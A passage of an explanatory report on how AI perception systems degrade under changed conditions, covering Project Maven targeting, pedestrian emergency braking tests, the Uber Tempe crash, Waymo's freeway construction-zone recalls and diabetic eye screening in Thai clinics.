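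Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% even in desert areas such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The 70% accuracy in Afghanistan may therefore be a poor guide to other deserts.

### Retraining during the war in Ukraine

The US responded by moving satellites over Ukraine and collecting new images of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Staff also asked suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon, for better models. Some retraining happened overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the team cut more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

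Detection scores began to recover, though Manson gives no figure. By May 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term that avoided calling them targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. David, who reviewed the book for the Literary Review, adds that upgrades a year later helped the Ukrainians find mobile missile launchers and air defence radars. In one case, they hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

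This is good evidence that the system became useful but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the number of locations sent to Ukraine doesn't show how many were real targets or how many targets the software missed. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The Lincoln Laboratory radar system produced 0.17 per square kilometre in a town, although it only had to detect two kinds of vehicle and used a different kind of image.

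At ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of 1,000 km² would produce 10,000. Rejecting them at one per second would take almost three hours. People may not check detections closely at that speed. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The recovery in scores after retraining does not predict how Maven would perform elsewhere. The developers had retrained the models on the tanks and landscape they were about to search, so the better scores applied to those conditions. Manson says everything trained in the desert or the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine, and there is no obvious reason to expect models retrained for Ukraine to do better in a third place. Even within Ukraine, tanks lined up on a road are probably easier to find than tanks scattered under trees. If the tests behind the 2024 figures came after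 the retraining, snow still halved Maven's accuracy.

Retraining also comes too late for the first days of a war, because developers first need images of the new conditions. To forecast the loss in performance, they needed to test the desert models on labelled images of snow and tanks before anyone relied on them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, argued that using AI in battle before it was ready was the only way to improve it and build soldiers' trust, Manson recounts in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. This meant sending systems to war with little operational testing.

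### An Air Force system that was confident and wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of another system, an experimental target recogniser. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account. The system performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the system was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

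Simpson said the system did poorly because it was trained on the wrong data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so the test cannot show which change mattered most. The change in angle alone might have been enough to cause the poor result, as it was in Shaya's radar experiments.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is a calibration failure, and it can be worse for an operator than the low accuracy itself. Suppose the system reports 100 missiles, each with 90% confidence. The operator expects about 10 mistakes but gets 75. If operators closely check only detections below 80% confidence, they will closely check none of these. A higher threshold would help only if correct detections scored higher than wrong ones, and Simpson did not say whether they did.

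False confidence also distorts how people combine evidence. If an independent report cut the odds that one of these objects is a missile by two-thirds, an officer who started from 90% would still think it 75% likely, while one who started from the true rate of 25% would think it 10% likely.

The Somalia operators switched the software off because they could see that it had mislabeled a cloud as a school bus. A wrong label that was plausible and had a high confidence score would not have alerted them. These scores are least reliable when conditions have changed, which is also when operators most need to know that the system is performing poorly.

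### Newer evidence, and detection on drones

No official accuracy percentage for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically, but it cites measures of speed and staffing, which don't show how often the system's detections are right. The system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using it matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, but this doesn't measure accuracy either.

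In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. But the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and a rise in deaths after Maven was introduced does not show that it caused the increase.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid that killed the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the strike was a mistake even though Maven detected the vehicle correctly, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it.

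Running the software on drones has proved harder. From 2023, the US collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships to train models for drones and drone boats. In 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that the models could do this "sometimes", and that automatic target recognition on the drones "has not been successful".

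On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. There were also organisational problems, as models arrived late, were difficult to fit to many different drones, and competed with software the drone makers already had. Manson gives no percentages, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance came from sea conditions.

People involved told Manson that the military would accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a miss would hit water. This assumes that civilian ships have had time to leave and that the software won't mistake an American ship for a Chinese one.

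## Automatic braking for pedestrians: test tracks and dark roads

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In 2011, Volvo sold the first cars in the US that could brake automatically for pedestrians. The public evidence is much better than for Project Maven, because independent bodies test the cars on tracks and police records show how often the cars hit people.

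### Deciding to brake

Most systems combine a radar behind the front grille with one or two cameras behind the windscreen, according to the American Automobile Association's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). The radar measures distance and speed, even in the dark, but picks up little detail. The cameras capture an object's shape but need light. A processor classifies each object, tracks it and predicts whether its path will cross the car's. If a collision seems likely, the system warns the driver and then brakes.

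A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at deceleration *a* stops in a distance of v² ÷ 2a, so it must start braking while the time to collision (distance divided by speed) is still at least v ÷ 2a. At a hard braking rate of 8.8 m/s², that is about 0.5 seconds at 20 mph and 0.8 seconds at 30 mph. But a person walking across the road enters the path of a car of ordinary width only about 0.65 seconds before reaching its centre line. At 30 mph, the car therefore has to predict that the person will keep walking and start braking while they are still to one side. If it predicts this too readily, it will brake for people who are only standing at the kerb.

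### AAA's track tests

In AAA's basic test, a single adult dummy with moving legs crosses a straight, dry road in daylight. The road is clear of other objects for about 5 metres to either side of the lane's centre and 23 metres along it, and staff clean the car's sensors each morning. AAA ran this test on four 2019 models and then made it harder. The table shows how many runs ended with each car avoiding the dummy.

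| Test | Chevrolet Malibu | Honda Accord | Tesla Model 3 | Toyota Camry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing by day, 20 mph | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 20 |
| Adult crossing by day, 30 mph | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 8 |
| Two adults at the roadside, 20 mph | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Child stepping out between parked cars, 20 mph | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 19 |
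| Adult crossing just after the car turns right | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Adult crossing at night, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

The Camry stopped every time in the basic test but didn't react to the child, or to the adult in its single run at 30 mph. At night, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting, none of the cars gave a warning or braked in any run.

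Sixteen runs without a reaction are strong evidence about the four cars tested but weak evidence about cars in general. AAA also used a different speed at night, although the Accord had avoided some collisions by day at speeds both below and above that one. The result should not have surprised the manufacturers, who had warned in every car's manual that the system might miss pedestrians in the dark.

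### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) examined 1,483 police-reported crashes in 18 US states. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. All the cars were 2017–2020 models on which pedestrian braking was optional, so the study could compare cars of the same model with and without it. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year (95% confidence interval, 14% to 38%), after adjustment for factors such as the driver's age and the headlights.

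Insurance records don't show how much each car is driven in the dark, so Cicchino estimated exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, because pedestrian braking shouldn't affect them. If cars without the system had 20 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these rear-end crashes, an odds ratio of 0.75 would mean that cars with it had 15. This analysis covered 646 pedestrian crashes.

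| Conditions | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Daylight | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |
| Car not turning | 0.66 | 0.51–0.87 |
| Car turning | 1.10 | 0.71–1.68 |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | 1.32 | 0.70–2.50 |

The system was associated with about a third fewer crashes in daylight and on lit roads, but no reduction on unlit roads. Only about 70 of the crashes happened on unlit roads, so the data there are compatible with anything from 25% fewer crashes to more than twice as many, and they don't show whether the system helps or harms. But the differences between unlit roads and daylight (p = 0.03) and between turning and not turning (p = 0.04) are unlikely to be due to chance.

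Better headlights don't explain the pattern. Most cars with pedestrian braking also had automatic high beams, and most cars without it did not. This difference could have exaggerated the benefit of pedestrian braking on lit roads at night. But it should have helped the equipped cars on unlit roads too, and they showed no benefit there.

AAA's tests therefore identified two conditions in which the systems later showed no measurable benefit, even though the crash study included no Teslas or Toyotas and more than two-thirds of its crashes involved Hondas or Subarus. The tests could not predict the size of the benefit because drivers on real roads usually brake for themselves, so even a system that stops in every track test prevents only the crashes that drivers would otherwise have had.

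The loss in darkness matters most for deaths. About 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened on dark, unlit roads, compared with 14% of all pedestrian crashes, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked the US government to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions. Cicchino cites an earlier forecast that an optimally designed system could cut pedestrians' risk of death by 84–87%. For serious and fatal crashes together, Cicchino's two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, neither distinguishable from zero.

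### Adding a night test

IIHS had rated pedestrian braking since 2019, but only in daylight. Its test was harder than AAA's basic one because it included a child stepping out from behind parked cars and an adult standing near the edge of the lane with their back to traffic. To design a night version, IIHS ran eight small SUVs through the daytime test on a dark, covered track. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) reports that performance typically fell from the top rating, "superior", to the second, "advanced", with high beams, and to the third, "basic", with low beams.

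This comparison isolates the effect of light better than AAA's because the cars, speeds and scenarios stayed the same. One car that used only radar did about as well in the dark as by day, as expected, but it had the worst daytime results. A Toyota C-HR with poor headlights did better on low beams than every other model, including two with good headlights, so headlight quality alone didn't explain the results in the dark.

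IIHS published its first official night ratings in August 2022. Of 23 vehicles, 19 had earned one of the top two ratings by day, but only 11 did so at night, as IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports. The four with low daytime ratings all had low night ratings too, but so did 8 of the 19 that had done well by day. A poor daytime score was therefore a reliable warning, while a good one said little about the dark. (Three of the vehicles used only radar, so IIHS based their night ratings on daytime runs.)

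Some manufacturers had already improved. The 2019 Camry never reacted to AAA's dummy at night, but the 2022 Camry avoided a crossing dummy at the same speed, even on low beams. The 2022 Malibu still earned no credit. IIHS made a good night score a condition of its higher safety award in 2023 and combined the day and night tests in 2024. AAA repeated its night test on four cars in 2025, and they avoided the dummy 60% of the time, up from zero in 2019. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) notes that results varied between models. Part of the improvement came before the night ratings, so the ratings can't explain all of it.

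### Reflective clothing

The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), also from IIHS, varied the clothes and the street lighting in tests of three 2023 SUVs driven towards a crossing dummy at 25 mph. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

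Reflective strips on the limbs and joints help drivers recognise a moving person, but two of the cars responded worse to a dummy wearing them. Under the crosswalk lighting that the US government recommends, the Mazda cut its speed by an average of 84% for a dummy in plain black but didn't slow at all when the black clothes had strips. The Honda never slowed for the strips or a reflective jacket under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces and not as a human shape.

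The sample was small, with three cars and at most three trials per combination of conditions. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) notes that the Honda had earned an "advanced" night rating and the Subaru a "superior" one. The ratings ranked the two cars correctly but did not indicate that a jacket could stop the Honda from braking. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing with standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design software too narrowly around them.

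Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material. Kidd and Spivey did not test this clothing, but AAA did in 2025. By day, the cars avoided a dummy wearing it 95% of the time. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy.

### Whether night-time crashes have fallen

There is no good evidence yet that better night scores have reduced crashes. IIHS (2025) wrote in October that the real-world value of a good-rated pedestrian system over a poor one "has yet to be established". Cicchino's crash data end in 2020, before most of the improved systems went on sale. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians* (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, 2023) found that pedestrian braking reduced crash risk by only 8% in Sweden, but its data also end in 2020, having started in 2015.

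National death counts don't settle the question. About 7,300 pedestrians died in the US in 2021, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA* gives a nearly identical estimate of 7,314 for 2023. But new cars replace old ones slowly, so few cars on the road in 2023 had the better systems, and many other things affect the total.

Cicchino's study will also be harder to repeat, because it depended on models that came both with and without pedestrian braking, and the feature is now standard on most new cars. In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule that requires it, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Researchers could instead compare how cars with good and poor night ratings perform on unlit roads, but those cars may also differ in their headlights and drivers.

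### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, which drove the whole trip while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

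| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
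| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her despite the darkness, radar at 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, at 5.2. When radar detected her, the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, roughly five times the distance it needed to stop with hard braking. The perception failure was in classification, as the system never identified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her.

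Uber's design made this much worse. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed her moving steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so even with a correct label, it might not have predicted that she would keep walking. A closed-track test with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk could have exposed this gap, even without darkness or clutter.

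The system finally identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the system could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

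Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber, which had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in late 2017 and rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators.

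## Waymo's driverless cars at freeway construction zones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, these taxis have no operator at the wheel who could brake, so Waymo depends heavily on keeping them to places and conditions they can handle.

### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as certain areas, road types and weather. In California, a company must state this domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit. The DMV grants the permit if it concludes that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk, and the company needs new approval before expanding the area, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*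 (2026) explains.

At the end of 2022, Waymo's domain in California covered San Francisco and parts of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California in November 2025.

Road conditions can change within the areas and types of road where a car is approved to drive. A freeway that is open at noon may have cones across two lanes at midnight, with people working behind them. The road is still on the approved map, so the car itself has to recognise that those lanes are closed.

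### From city streets to freeways

Avoiding freeways made Waymo's taxis slow. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 21-mile race across Phoenix in 2023 in which a Tesla took about 26 minutes by freeway and a Waymo took nearly 55 on other roads.

In January 2024, Waymo announced that it would start driving on Phoenix freeways with nobody at the wheel and only employees as passengers. It had already driven cars and heavy trucks for millions of miles on freeways with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). On 12 November 2025, it began offering freeway rides to some members of the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and it later added Miami and Austin.

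The evidence Waymo published for offering freeway rides was general. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, along with "comprehensive testing", but gives no failure rates and doesn't mention construction zones. Waymo also showed reporters videos of its cars coping with hydroplaning vehicles, flooding and animals on the road, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

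Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events are rarer on freeways, which leaves fewer chances to see how the system responds, according to a report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025). Because mileage alone was weak evidence, Waymo added simulations and closed-course tests. But these cover only the situations that engineers think to create, and Waymo did not say how many lane closures they included.

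### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures, according to its filing with the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

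On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June, it decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so the recall meant updating the software and reporting the defect to the government. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 cars hit anything or injured anyone.

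Twelve of the 13 errors happened on two days, which suggests that they were not independent. All the cars run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing closures, but their habits vary more from one driver to the next.

In its report, Waymo attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone", "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs. For the Bay Area cars, Waymo gives both explanations without saying how many cars each applied to. The distinction matters because training on more pictures of cones might help a car that doesn't recognise a closure but would do little for one that recognises it and enters anyway.

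### How moderate hazards can produce a wrong priority

The recall report doesn't explain how Waymo's software weighs hazards. An invented example shows how a car could enter a closed lane even though no single hazard justified doing so.

Suppose a car approaches a construction zone. It can stay in the open lane, where a van is cutting in ahead, a truck is drifting over its lane line and another car is following too closely, or it can drive between the cones into the closed lane, which looks empty. The software gives each option a penalty score and chooses the one with the lower score.

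Each hazard in the open lane carries a penalty of 2 points. The penalty for entering a closed lane is 10 points multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed. The truck hides some of the cones, so this confidence is 50% and the penalty is 5 points.

| Hazards in the open lane | Confidence that the other lane is closed | Cost of open lane | Cost of closed lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
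| 1 | 50% | 2 | 5 | Open lane |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 5 | Open lane |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 5 | Closed lane |
| 3 | 90% | 6 | 9 | Open lane |

The car makes the wrong choice only when all three hazards are present and its confidence that the lane is closed is low. Engineers could prevent the error by improving recognition so that confidence rises above 60%, or by raising the penalty for entering a closed lane above 12 points. Both changes carry a risk, because a car that avoids anything resembling a closed lane may brake hard for a stray cone in fast traffic.

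A test that presented hazards one or two at a time would reveal no fault in this software. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 kinds of hazard make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Hazards on real roads also don't combine at random. A lane closure forces drivers to merge, which brings the van, the truck and the tailgater together where the cones are hardest to see. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the car "started freaking out" near a merge (Washington Times, 2026).

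### What the June fix covered

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. It told NHTSA that the software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The software also responded better to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

Other parts of the fix were outside the car's software. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and keep cars away from them, and it gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

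The fix seemed a sensible response to both stated causes, with slower speeds and remote help as a backup. But Waymo's report doesn't describe how the company tested it or give an error rate from before or after. The earlier changes, made after the Phoenix incidents, had not prevented the Bay Area incidents a month later.

### The November incidents

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The June fix was meant to prevent this type of error. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive ahead of traffic to slow or stop it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked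 it.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson said the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

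On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came four days after the Burlingame incident, while Waymo was still offering freeway rides. Waymo again reported no collisions or injuries.

Waymo has not publicly explained why the June fix failed at Burlingame. The fix included a better response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement would not have applied to the traffic break if the break happened on an open road with no cones or signs.

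In its June recall, Waymo described the defect as entering "freeway construction zones". In its November recall, it described cars that enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane in unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Police and road crews also close lanes for crashes, debris and stranded vehicles, often without notice, and a list of planned construction would not include those closures. The new wording suggests that Waymo had defined the original problem too narrowly, although Waymo has not said how many of the 11 closures it knew about in advance.

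The June fix may still have reduced the error rate. The first recall listed 13 incidents in 38 days and the second listed 11 in 40 days, but these totals are not comparable because the later recall covers more vehicles and a wider class of closures, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the earlier period. A fair comparison would use incidents per closure encountered, but Waymo has not published the number of closures its cars encountered. It is also unclear whether any cars entered closed lanes between late June, when service resumed, and the start of October.

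By 30 November, Waymo still had no final fix. The interim remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways, which in effect returned Waymo to a smaller operational design domain. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable.

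### School buses, floods and a hidden police officer

Waymo's other recalls show similar problems with unusual situations. In December 2025, it recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

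In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Six months earlier, Waymo had shown reporters videos of hazards that included flooding, but a video of a car handling a flood doesn't establish how often it does so.

In both cases, the car could detect the hazard and still respond wrongly, so a test that scored only detection would have missed the defect. Waymo might also need to test beyond the first few seconds of a car's reaction, because a car that stops correctly for a bus can still start moving again too early.

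On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall about intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In this clear case of clutter, a car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing van usually assumes that the officer is still there. Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November.

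### A good average with a repeated failure

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. Potter cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Insurance claims, which don't depend on Waymo's own crash reports, also show a lower injury rate than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall and 90% less frequent than for people driving the latest generation of cars, many of which have features such as automatic braking. Older cars in the comparison group therefore explain little of the difference.

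These results don't conflict with the freeway recalls. The simplest reason is that driving through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, which very slightly lowers the crash rate.

Even if some of these incidents had ended in crashes, the average might have hidden them. Let *w* be the share of human drivers' crashes that are of a given type, and *r* the driverless cars' rate for that type divided by the human rate. The overall ratio is the sum over all types:

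R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A rare type has a small *w*, so it contributes little even if *r* is high. The figures below are invented and show injury crashes over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 40 | 3 | 93% fewer |
| In freeway construction zones | 1 | 3 | three times as many |
| All others | 59 | 12 | 80% fewer |
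| Total | 100 | 18 | 82% fewer |

Here the driverless cars are three times as dangerous as human drivers in construction zones, but have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. If they matched human drivers in construction zones, they would have 84% fewer injury crashes overall, a difference of only two percentage points.

Waymo's real crash reductions also vary by crash type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study that divided crashes over 56.7 million Waymo miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, which are common on city streets but absent from the main lanes of a freeway.

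Most of Waymo's record also predates its public freeway service. By the end of 2025, when that service was seven weeks old, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, about three-fifths of the 270 million in the newer analysis. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than a month in the first half of 2026. The 82% figure is therefore mainly evidence about city driving. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, especially those with closed lanes.

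The absence of collisions in closed lanes is only somewhat reassuring, because the two recalls list just 24 incidents. If each had carried an independent 12% chance of a crash, or about one in eight, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no crashes, so the record can't rule out a risk that high. Many of the incidents happened on the same days, probably under similar conditions, so they provide less information than 24 independent ones would, and the true risk could be higher. Workers on foot would bear much of that risk, and the average for city streets doesn't show how well the cars would avoid them.

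## Screening for diabetic eye disease in working clinics

Unlike a driverless car, which has to act on whatever its sensors pick up, software that reads medical images can decline to give a result when an image is poor. This protects the software's accuracy, but the clinic still has a patient who needs a result.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and early detection and treatment can often prevent sight loss. Some countries therefore offer regular retinal photographs to people with diabetes. England's national programme produces more than 12 million photographs a year, and up to three trained people grade each patient's images (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic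 retinopathy*).

### What the software has to decide

A grader checks a photograph of the retina for tiny bulges in the vessel walls, spots of blood, and pale deposits. The grades run from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. Graders also look for damage to the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. Disease is "referable" if it is serious enough for the patient to see an eye specialist, which usually means moderate retinopathy or worse, or swelling of the macula. The main forms of clutter in these photographs are blur, shadow and cataract (a clouded lens), which can hide the signs of disease.

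A system's score can depend heavily on the grading scale used. *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Color Retinal Photographs* (Grzybowski, Singhanetr and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch test of IDx-DR, an American system. The system detected 68% of referable cases by one scale and 91% by another.

### Google's system in development

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google made deep learning the standard method for detecting diabetic eye disease with a study of a network trained on about 128,000 retinal photographs from the US and India. They tested the network on two other sets, EyePACS-1 (9,963 images from American clinics) and Messidor-2 (1,748 images from France). They took the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists as the right answer for each image.

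With the threshold set to keep false alarms rare, sensitivity was 90.3% on EyePACS-1 and 87.0% on Messidor-2. Specificity was about 98% and the AUC was 0.99 on both. Gulshan and colleagues calculated these figures only from images clear enough to grade fully, which left out more than a tenth of EyePACS-1.

A 2019 test on Thai patients also could not show how often the system would reject a photograph, because the test set contained no ungradable ones. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports results on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme, an external validation in the country where Google planned to use the system. The system found 97% of referable cases, compared with 74% for human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%).

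### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Before they used Google's system, Thai nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The reply typically took another week or two. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports waits of up to 10 weeks and says that Google's system was meant to give a result in 10 minutes.

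In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses began using the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces, where they watched screenings and interviewed nurses. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but not to judge how severe the disease was, so an instant grade was useful to them. Some also hoped the grade would persuade doctors who dismissed their assessments.

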